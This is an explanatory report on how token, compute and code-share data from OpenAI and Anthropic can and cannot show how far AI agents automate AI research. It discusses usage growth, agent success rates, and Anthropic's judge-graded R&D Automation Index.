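# Reading AI research automation from compute and token usage data

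## What would it mean for AI to automate AI research, and why look at compute and tokens?

AI research automation means using AI systems to do parts of AI development, from writing code to choosing what to study. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), already do a good deal of it. Their staff give work to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps with little or no human input between steps.

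People disagree about what it means for AI to automate AI research. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than humans would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some experts see today's agents as the early stages of such a feedback loop, while others see them as about as mundane as spreadsheets replacing paper. Part of the disagreement is about degree, which a lab can measure up to a point. It knows how much text its agents read and write, how long they run, how much computing power they use and what that costs. It is harder to tell from these figures how far the automation has gone, because they all measure effort rather than results.

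### The stages of AI research

AI research is mostly experimental. Someone has an idea for improving a model, designs a test, writes the code, runs it on a cluster of chips and interprets the result. Agents are much further along in coding than in design, so it helps to separate the two, although *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats them as one stage. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

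At the idea stage, a researcher decides which question to pursue and, many times a day, what to try next. Anthropic tested its Claude models on deciding what to try next. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's or the model's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the scores are better for comparing models with each other than with researchers.

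In an April 2026 project that tested experimental design, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: can a weak model reliably supervise a stronger one? The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. Success was measured by how much they recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

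Agents do more in coding than in any other stage of AI research. At the workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report, one lab employee described using internal AI tools to build around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which future models train. One person could not have written nearly that many without them.

Then someone has to run the experiment and watch it, since large runs crash and drift. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic, training jobs started failing by the tens of thousands, and an engineer gave the problem to Claude while jobs were still failing. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days.

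Finally, analysis often means reading more output than any person could. The Claude that judged those 129 next steps was doing this kind of work. Toner and colleagues say language models are also used in place of human judges at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions.

Anecdotes like these show that agents can take part at every stage, but not how often they do. Measuring that requires sorting a large body of agent work by type, which requires a more detailed list of tasks. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, attempts to provide one. It is named after the United States government's database of occupations. It lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are its own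 guesses.

### Tokens and compute

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, roughly a short word or part of one. Labs bill customers by the token, so they already have systems for counting tokens. They can also value their own staff's use in money by multiplying the number of tokens by the API price, the public price they charge outside developers. This value is notional, since the lab does not pay itself that price.

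Agents use far more tokens than a person chatting with a model does. To fix a bug, an agent reads the relevant files, writes out some reasoning, issues a command and reads the output. It may repeat these steps hundreds of times, and it may start other agents to work alongside it.

Every token takes compute (computing power), which is measured in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or money. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter, or adjustable number, it uses. A model using 100 billion parameters would then need about 200 billion operations per token, and one using 10 billion would need about 20 billion. A million tokens can therefore take very different amounts of compute, and outsiders who do not know the model's size cannot convert between tokens and compute.

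Agents share a lab's chips with other work. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, usually in a run that the lab plans months ahead. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. It generates huge numbers of tokens in this stage, but as practice rather than to do research. Experiment compute is used for trial runs that test research ideas before the lab commits to them. Internal inference means running trained models for the lab's own staff and agents, and serving customers means running them for people outside the lab.

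Research automation ought to show up first in internal inference, but it can also increase experiment compute. When an agent launches a training run to test an idea, its tokens count as internal inference and the run counts as experiment compute. An agent that proposes ten experiments where a person would have proposed one also needs the chips to run all ten. Sorting compute by activity also hides the purpose of the work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) sketch a disclosure form that would have separate lines for capabilities research, other research, safeguards, customers and idle chips.

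### From tokens to faster progress

The case for reading anything about the pace of AI into token counts depends on a chain of four claims:

1. Agents consume more tokens.
2. With those tokens they complete more useful tasks.
3. Those tasks raise the effective labour of human researchers. The factor by which AI multiplies that labour is the labour uplift.
4. More effective labour makes AI capabilities improve faster. The factor by which the overall pace has risen above an earlier baseline is the acceleration.

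Usage data is direct evidence only for the first claim, and that data is incomplete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says its figures for coding agents cover most but not all usage, because the tools keep changing. Total recorded usage can also jump because metering improves or because staff who do no research use the tools more.

Agents can also waste tokens. An agent can spend an afternoon on an approach that fails, or it may succeed but write twice as many lines of code as the job needed. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A July note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists some possible reasons. AI code may be more than twice as verbose as human code for the same function, or researchers may be producing code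 because they enjoy it, even though it adds nothing to the research.

A task can be useful and still add little to anyone's effective labour. METR considers a case where AI speeds people up more than twentyfold, but on low-stakes code that nobody would otherwise have written and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. At a twentyfold speedup, an hour of this work is worth one to four hours of ordinary coding, so the true gain is between nothing and fourfold even though the volume of code is twenty times higher. People also have to check what agents produce. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools. That result is now old, and the method behind it is becoming less reliable. In a February update, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Those were probably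 the tasks where AI helps most, so METR regards its newer estimate as a likely lower bound.

The step from labour to progress is the most contested. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it gets faster, gives the basic reason for doubt. If agents speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

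If coding takes 40% of a project and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.6 times faster. Even instantaneous coding would make it only 1.67 times faster. Compute also limits progress, because more ideas are of little use if the chips can test only as many as before. Informed people disagree widely about how much these limits matter. METR's note contains a guess that researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5 for overall research progress to double. Redwood Research, a safety research group, guesses about five in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic's own estimate was roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which Redwood takes to mean about fortyfold and does not believe. These estimates are not all of exactly the same quantity, but differences of definition are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

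Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that agents might take over nearly all of the work while progress is still limited by one task that only people can do, such as setting the overall direction. Every measure of automation would then be high, but AI would improve no faster than before. If agents later learned to do that last task, progress could speed up sharply while the measures barely changed.

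Progress can also speed up for unrelated reasons. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, when coding agents were still primitive. Faster progress therefore does not confirm that the chain holds.

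### Why benchmark scores leave a gap

Testing models directly with benchmarks is an alternative to relying on usage data, which has many weak points. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and several cover work that AI researchers do, such as repairing software or replicating a published paper. Benchmarks are repeatable and mostly public, but they concentrate on software engineering and favour tasks with a clear specification and a checkable answer. Epoch AI contrasts retraining a small, old language model with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. A realistic test of the second kind of work would need a lab's own code, data and records of past experiments, and a lab is unlikely to share any of these. Most benchmarks also test an AI working alone, while much of the work inside labs involves people and agents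 together.

Tests also become less informative once models reach the top of them. When Anthropic assessed the risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Benchmarks do have an advantage in timing. A leading indicator moves before the change people want to detect, and a lagging indicator moves after it. AI systems can do a task before anyone relies on them for it, so Toner and colleagues class benchmarks as possible leading indicators and signs from inside the labs as lagging ones. Chan and colleagues concede that many of their own measures lag too, and warn that by the time these look worrying there may be much less room to intervene. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends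 on the change being tracked. Token use lags behind a model's ability to do research work, but it could still rise before that work produces better models.

Governments have a fairly direct interest in this data. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems are used outside it. A government that wanted to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, or to tie its rules to the pace of automation, would first have to know that pace. Forecasters want the data because they now extrapolate whichever trend is easiest to measure. Epoch AI would like to see labs' usage logs sorted by task, which would give forecasters a more relevant trend to extrapolate. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that any agreement to slow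 AI development would need a trustworthy account of how compute is used.

Labs have their own reasons to measure how much AI is automating their research. Several have safety policies that call for stronger precautions once AI speeds up research by a certain amount. Anthropic's threshold refers to making two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year, and a company cannot tell whether it has crossed such a threshold without measurements. OpenAI also argues that the public needs this information to have a say in how AI develops, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives much the same reason. Even if these reasons are sincere, a lab raising money also gains from looking as though its research is taking off. Toner and colleagues list that incentive among the reasons voluntary disclosures tend to be patchy.

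### Two proposals for what to measure

Two publications from early 2026 frame most of this discussion. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published Toner and colleagues' report in January. The report grew out of a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from frontier labs, government, academia and civil society. It proposes indicators in three categories: measures of broad AI ability, benchmarks specific to AI research, and signs from inside the companies. The last category includes how labs divide their research spending, whom they hire, how large a task they trust to an agent, and how long they keep their best model to themselves. The report marks the indicators that seem especially valuable or especially easy to collect. It gives both marks to researchers' own impressions but neither to the division of spending, the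 indicator closest to compute data.

The workshop also concluded that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can each reconcile most new data with their view. If agents master more tasks, sceptics can say those were the easy ones, and if agents get stuck, those who expect an explosion can blame poor software tools. Toner and colleagues still wanted the data collected, but doubted it would settle the argument in advance.

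Chan and colleagues' paper, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), followed in March and sets out fourteen metrics in four groups. Experimental metrics come from tests on AI systems, including contests between people, AI systems and mixed teams. Survey-based metrics come from staff reports of how much they gain from AI and what part it plays in major decisions. Operational metrics track daily work, such as how researchers use their time and how often AI output is defective. Organisational metrics cover headcount, what agents may do without approval, how compute is distributed, and the capital share, which is compute spending as a fraction of all spending on AI research and development.

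None of the fourteen metrics is a plain count of tokens. The closest is the share of compute used for internal inference, but a rise in that share doesn't show which stage of research the agents are working on. In September 2026, OpenAI tried to show this by sorting its agents' tokens into Epoch AI's six categories of research work.

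## How much do OpenAI's researchers use AI agents, and for what?

OpenAI published the sorted token data on 6 September 2026, as part of a wider account of how its research staff use coding agents. At the same time, it announced that it had met its target from the previous autumn of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI uses its own measurements to decide whether it has met these targets, so it has a stake in the results.

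OpenAI released a second report, *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November, with figures for October. Use had grown so fast that the August figures in the first report were far out of date.

### Daily use in dollars

OpenAI ranks everyone in its research organisation by how much they use coding agents, and values that use at API prices. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day. The researcher at the 90th percentile, who used more than nine in ten colleagues did, was using more than $7,000 worth. For October, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a median of $2,400, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives a figure of up to $23,000 for top researchers. At 250 working days a year, these daily amounts add up as follows:

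| | Mid-August, per day | Mid-August, per year | October, per day | October, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | $600 | $150,000 | $2,400 | $600,000 |
| Heavy users | $7,000 | $1.75 million | $23,000 | $5.75 million |

An experienced software developer in the United States earns about $150,000 a year, although frontier labs pay their researchers a good deal more. The median OpenAI researcher was therefore using tokens worth about one developer's salary in August and about four developers' salaries in October.

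That comparison may overstate the agents' cost. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI has not disclosed what it actually costs to run them. The API price is also a poor guide to what the work is worth to OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI sets no limit on how much AI its employees use, so a researcher has little reason to ask whether a $500 task is worth $500. A survey of 101 people for the November report gives a better estimate of that value. The median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, though, and people may answer differently if they would really lose colleagues.

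OpenAI counts any member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. This may explain part of the gap between the median and the 90th percentile, which was more than eleven times the median in August. Kahn attributes the gap to confidence, saying that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly. But a manager and an engineer who builds training systems would probably use very different numbers of tokens even if they were equally comfortable with agents.

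Because of this gap, the median is a poor guide to total use. If the top 10% of researchers each used at least $7,000 a day, and the next 40% at least $600, the average across the organisation was at least $940 a day, even if everyone else used nothing. The true average was probably well above that.

### How fast use has grown

The median was $0 in the first week of January, according to a Korean-language summary of OpenAI's charts, Park (2026), *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치*. Many staff were probably still on holiday that week, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) read the chart as showing almost nothing through February, about $50 by April and about $150 by June. The median then stayed nearly flat into July before climbing to about $600 in August.

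Willison's best guess is that the climb began when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the dollar figures are harder to interpret. A better model can lead people to give it more work, which is the change that matters for research automation. But if it also has a higher price per token, spending rises even when researchers use the same number of tokens.

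In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson of Epoch AI fitted trends to OpenAI's data, allowing the growth rate to change at certain dates, and found monthly doubling in the most recent stretch. The estimate came out in early October, before OpenAI published its October figure. That figure fits the estimate closely, since going from $600 to $2,400 in two months takes two doublings. Growth this fast cannot last long, because another year of it would bring the median to nearly $10 million a day.

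Counting tokens avoids the problem of changing prices. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, counted the output tokens that OpenAI's employees generated with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent. The median researcher generated more than 50 times as many in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* gives the figure as 56. A 56-fold increase over seven months is one doubling roughly every five weeks. The count combines both products, so it would not rise just because researchers moved the same amount of work from ChatGPT to Codex.

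Token use also grew quickly in parts of OpenAI that do no research. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June as in November. Researchers' use grew much faster, but some of their growth probably has the same causes as the legal staff's, such as better tools and colleagues sharing tips.

This count includes only output tokens, which the model writes, so it excludes everything an agent reads. An agent searching a large codebase for one faulty line may read far more than it writes. The dollar figures should reflect more of this work, since API customers pay for input as well as output. Some Codex use is also closer to chat than to agent work. In one week in June, about 40% of turns in Codex involved no external tool, such as a program for running code or searching files. Johnston and colleagues give that figure for Codex generally, not for OpenAI's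 researchers, and they warn that tool use is an imperfect sign of how independently an agent is working.

Agents are also unusually easy to use at OpenAI, where staff know the models well, share instructions for using them and often work close to the systems under development. By June, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated across the two products, compared with 63.3% for business customers and 16.5% for individual users. Other frontier labs may be more like OpenAI than like its customers, but it is still risky to infer their growth rates from OpenAI's.

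### Agent-workdays

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run, counting eight hours of running time by one agent as an agent-workday to match a standard human workday. Before June 2026, agents across the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, which is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. In October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or nearly 46 hours.

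OpenAI's August figure measures how long agents ran, so eight hours spent on a dead end count in full. If a researcher has three agents try the same problem and keeps the best answer, the running time of all three counts. Kahn's article opens by describing the figure as more than three days of research output for every day that people work, but OpenAI did not measure output.

Between mid-August and October, the median dollar figure quadrupled while average running time less than doubled. Part of the difference may come from comparing a median with an average, since the median would rise faster if ordinary users were catching up with heavy ones. Each hour of running time may also have become more expensive, because agents were processing more tokens per hour or running on models with higher prices. The published figures are not enough to tell which of these happened. An agent that processes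 twice as many tokens in an hour may be doing more work, but a higher price alone would not mean that more work was done.

A researcher can only reach 46 agent-hours in a day by running several agents at once. In October, according to The Rundown AI, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. When Johnston and colleagues studied Codex users in general in June, only somewhat more than 10% ran three or more at once at any point in a given week.

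OpenAI's September count of agents includes subagents, which an agent starts for itself to handle parts of a task. A researcher who types one request could therefore be counted as running four agents if the first agent divides the work among three helpers. If running time includes subagents in the same way, an hour of work by all four would add four hours to the total. The number of agent-workdays could then rise because OpenAI had redesigned its tools to split up tasks more often, with no change in what researchers delegate.

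### What the agents work on

O*NET, the government database after which Epoch AI named its task list, describes about 1,000 occupations, but too broadly for sorting OpenAI's tokens. The closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task on its list is analysing problems in order to develop hardware and software solutions. Almost anything an AI engineer does would fit. The six categories that Epoch AI published in June follow the research cycle:

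1. **Decide:** choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. **Design:** developing research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. **Build:** writing code and assembling datasets.
4. **Run:** carrying out training runs and tests, operating the hardware and serving models to users.
5. **Analyse:** studying experiments, models, their use in the world and other people's research.
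6. **Communicate:** sharing findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

Each category is divided into subcategories, and each subcategory into tasks. Run has three subcategories: watching training runs and fixing them when they go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task in two if it thought AI might take over the parts at very different times. It also divided work that depends on "taste" more finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people seem to disagree about when AI will be able to do such work.

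At level 3 of Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a broad request, and a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. OpenAI's chart uses the categories but not the ratings, so it shows which kinds of work agents use tokens for, but not how much of each task they do.

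OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI agents in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure made up the largest part of use in January, but there were also notable increases elsewhere, especially in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of output tokens.

The small share of tokens that goes to planning fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, but it is weak evidence that agents have little influence on planning. Total use grew so much that planning could have increased many times over and still be a tiny fraction. Token counts also measure length rather than importance. An agent can recommend dropping a line of research in one paragraph, while the code for a single experiment may run to thousands of lines, so planning might account for very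 few tokens even if agents made most of the important choices.

In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. Interviews are limited evidence, but these suggest that agents had begun to contribute to ideas, the part of research where their token share was smallest.

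Epoch AI raises the more general problem that its taxonomy describes research as people do it now, while AI systems may eventually do it differently. For example, people write memos to summarise results for each other, but agents might share results in another way. Token use for memos could then fall because agents no longer needed to write them, even as they took over more of the research.

### How often the agents succeed

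OpenAI also estimated how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded in a random 2% of conversations from January to July. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long each would probably take a person and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. It also left out chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose over the period at several levels of difficulty.

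Agents still often needed help with longer tasks. Over the last six months of that period, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or extended help, so it is hard to tell how much of the researcher's time these successes took.

The November report's stricter measure counts only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

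The Rundown AI cautions that the mix of tasks changed over the same months. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents handle well and delegated more of those, which would raise success rates even if the models had not improved. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as they came to trust them more, which would hide some of the models' improvement. Comparing tasks of similar length only partly corrects for this, because two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

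Udinmwen reports such a difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. Run monitoring was also among the areas where OpenAI had seen notable growth by August. Researchers may have moved towards the tasks that agents do well, but the growth could equally have come from them delegating more overall.

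Excluding uncertain outcomes probably affects the success rates too. It is much easier to tell whether an agent has fixed a crashed training job than whether it has proposed a good research direction. If open-ended tasks were excluded more often, the success rates apply best to work with a clear right answer. Benchmarks have the same weakness, although OpenAI's data comes from real work.

### Code, experiments and requests for help

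OpenAI says its researchers are also contributing code faster and running more experiments. It considers the amount of code easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress. Experiments are somewhat closer to research results. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

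The figure is an average over people who run experiments, not the whole research organisation, so it depends on who counts as active. If agents made it easy for more people to run an occasional small experiment, the total number of experiments would rise but the average might fall. The average also doesn't account for the size of experiments, so ten quick tests can count for more than one large run that settles an important question.

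OpenAI found that the number of experiments rose along with the use of Codex, but its available compute also grew significantly over the same period. More compute would allow more experiments even if researchers wrote all the code themselves. A simple correlation across the organisation can't separate the two causes, but OpenAI could do so by comparing teams that had similar amounts of compute but adopted agents at different times.

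OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as its usage figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become bottlenecks and compute may become a tighter limit. Chips are already in demand. When restrictions on some training freed chips in the summer, researchers quickly found other uses for them. Still, OpenAI says the data fits a widespread impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up research.

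One piece of evidence does not depend on counting anything the agents produce. Researchers at OpenAI have long asked other teams for technical support in an internal channel, and the number of new posts there per day has fallen. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments also saw attendance decline during 2026, and one stopped holding them. (Kahn reports that several teams stopped, but OpenAI mentions only one.)

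Longer answers or extra agents would not by themselves produce this decline in posts. The decline suggests that agents are answering questions that colleagues used to answer, which matches the growth in tokens for technical help. Asking an agent also saves time for both the person with the problem and the colleague who would have answered. But the channel is only one of several places to ask for help, and posts would also fall if the infrastructure broke less often or if researchers sent more questions privately. OpenAI could test the explanation by checking whether posts fell most among the researchers who had adopted agents most heavily.

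## How much of Anthropic's research is led by AI?

By Anthropic's own count, published in September, its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Anthropic sorted pieces of work by who was in charge of them, while OpenAI's figures mostly record how much its agents run and consume. Anthropic's measure is closer to what most people mean by automation, but it requires someone or something to judge who was in charge. Before September, Anthropic's best-known evidence was about how much code its engineers produced and how much of it Claude wrote.

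### Eight times as much code

In Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Later in the essay, they compare how much code a typical engineer merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 with the figure for 2024 alone. Merged code is code added to the shared codebase, so this measure excludes discarded drafts.

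Fortune (2026) compares the figure with the years before 2025, and *RSI Is the New AGI* compares it with the first quarter of 2023. The choice of baseline within 2021–2024 matters little, because output per engineer was flat over that period. A 2024 baseline is safer than one that includes 2025, when output began to climb. If engineers in 2025 averaged twice the old rate, the 2021–2025 average would be 1.2 times the old rate, and an eightfold rise over 2024 would be only a 6.7-fold rise over that average.

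Claude very probably caused most of the increase in output per engineer. The timing of the increase is better evidence for this than its size. Output began to climb when Claude started running code, rather than only suggesting it for an engineer to paste, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Hiring can't explain a rise in output per engineer, and Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code.

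That does not show who was directing the work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Tom's Hardware, called the essay a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. Favaro and Clark would accept part of this, since they describe engineers directing and reviewing Claude's code and say that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

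### The share of code that AI writes

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only code merged to production. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps and because other software generated some of the remaining lines.

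Together, the two code figures suggest that the 80% estimate is very conservative. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% amounts to 1.6 times the engineer's 2024 output. People seem unlikely to be typing more code than before, since one employee in the essay had written none for about five months. More likely, much of the remainder is automatically generated code or Claude's work that the attribution system missed. If Claude's true share were 95%, the remainder would be 0.4 times the 2024 output, which is more plausible.

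Definitions vary between companies too. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar percentage in April, but his figure covered code that OpenAI's models had written or co-written. A line that a model drafted and a person reworked might count at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. Google has reportedly put its share at about 50%. This is only weak evidence that Google is behind in automating AI research, since much of its code runs products such as search and email.

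Even a well-defined share of code written by AI is a poor measure of productivity. Engineers who write only a tenth of the code aren't necessarily ten times as productive. Redwood Research examined the claim that Claude writes 90% of the code and guessed that such a share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code with very little value.

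Suppose an engineer used to write 1,000 lines of code a week, all of them needed. The engineer still writes those 1,000 lines, and agents now add 9,000 more for dashboards, one-off scripts and tidying that nobody would have paid a person to do. AI writes 90% of the code, and the number of lines has risen tenfold. If each agent-written line is worth 5% as much as one of the engineer's, the 9,000 lines are worth 450 of the engineer's, and the week's code is worth 1.45 times what it was before.

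The result depends heavily on that 5%. At 20%, the agents' lines would be worth 1,800 of the old ones, and the gain would be 2.8-fold. AI's share would also be 90% if agents wrote 900 of the original 1,000 lines and nothing else, but the code would then be worth the same as before, and any gain would come from what the engineer did with the spare time.

A reader of Redwood's analysis expected at least a fourfold gain, arguing that good engineering organisations review code before accepting it, so a gain below twofold would mean that quality at Anthropic had fallen a long way. But code can be well written, pass review and still have little value, as with a dashboard that matters very little. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code, which was worse than human code in late 2025, had roughly caught up by June. Redwood could still be right about the gain even if it had, although METR's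 Thomas Kwa calculates an uplift above twofold if the extra code is as good and as concise as the old.

One estimate of how much AI-assisted work is extra comes from December 2025, when Anthropic reported that its staff would not otherwise have done 27% of the tasks Claude helped with. Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic* covers this finding under a headline about AI doing 27% of Anthropic's work, which is a different claim. That headline is also easy to confuse with the 26% figure from August 2026. If the proportion was similar for code, people wanted most of Claude's code anyway, and the hypothetical engineer is an extreme case. However, the proportion may be very different when measured in lines of code rather than tasks, and people have probably handed over more marginal work since then as agents have improved.

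Extra work can also be valuable. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes should count for something even though nobody had planned to make them, but for less than four years of labour, since Anthropic had evidently not considered the errors worth that much of anyone's time.

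The share of code is also becoming less useful as an indicator because it can rise by less than 20 percentage points from its May level, however much more of the research Claude takes over. Tracking further changes requires a measure of the decisions around the code.

### Grading who leads

Anthropic tries to measure this with its R&D Automation Index, which it published on 17 September together with measurements of how it oversees its agents and divides its compute. The index tracks how far AI, rather than people, is building the next version of itself. It grades work inside the company on the 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI published in June. The August values below come from a Korean-language summary, Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

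| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | AI adds nothing, is an occasional convenience, or speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives | under 10% |
| 3 (collaborates) | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together | 64% to 74% |
| 4 (leads) | AI does most of the task from a broad request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
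| 5 (autonomous) | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | 0% |

Anthropic reported the 26%, the 0% and a total of more than 90% for levels 3 and above. The other two entries follow from those by subtraction.

Most press coverage focused on the 26%. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, sensibly puts "leads" in quotation marks. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, says the risk of moving from "collaborates" to "leads" is that AI would make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Work can reach level 4 well before AI makes such decisions, because a person still makes the request and so chooses the goal.

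Favaro and Clark's June essay draws a useful comparison with how people's responsibilities grow at Anthropic. A new employee is told to fix a broken button. Someone with more experience is given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Level 4 corresponds roughly to the employee with the network problem. Anthropic's April project on weak supervisors probably belongs there too, since people chose the problem and the agents worked out the method. The 26% is therefore a poor measure of how much of Anthropic's research direction Claude sets.

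A language model, called the judge model, assigns the levels. According to Park, outside verification would require that labs use a common method and that a third party or another company's model check the judge.

The judge matters a lot here because most of the work is just below level 4. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find out why a model scores badly on a test, and step in twice over three hours. Two careful people could read that transcript and disagree about its level. The work belongs at level 3 if the researcher was making the important decisions, and at level 4 if the agent was running the investigation and only needed correcting.

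Mistakes at this boundary would not cancel out, even if the judge were equally likely to err in each direction. Suppose the true split is 68% at level 3 and 26% at level 4, and the judge puts a tenth of each in the other level. That would move 6.8 points of work up and only 2.6 points down, so Anthropic would report about 30% at level 4 instead of 26%. A steady error would distort a trend less, but if Anthropic switched to a newer model as the judge, it would have to regrade its old samples to tell whether the research had changed or only the grading.

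Anthropic's next-step test provides some evidence that a Claude judge does not always favour AI. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, compared with 64% for the best model on the original detours. The judge could still have a milder bias, and picking the better of two next steps is a different task from deciding who led a piece of work.

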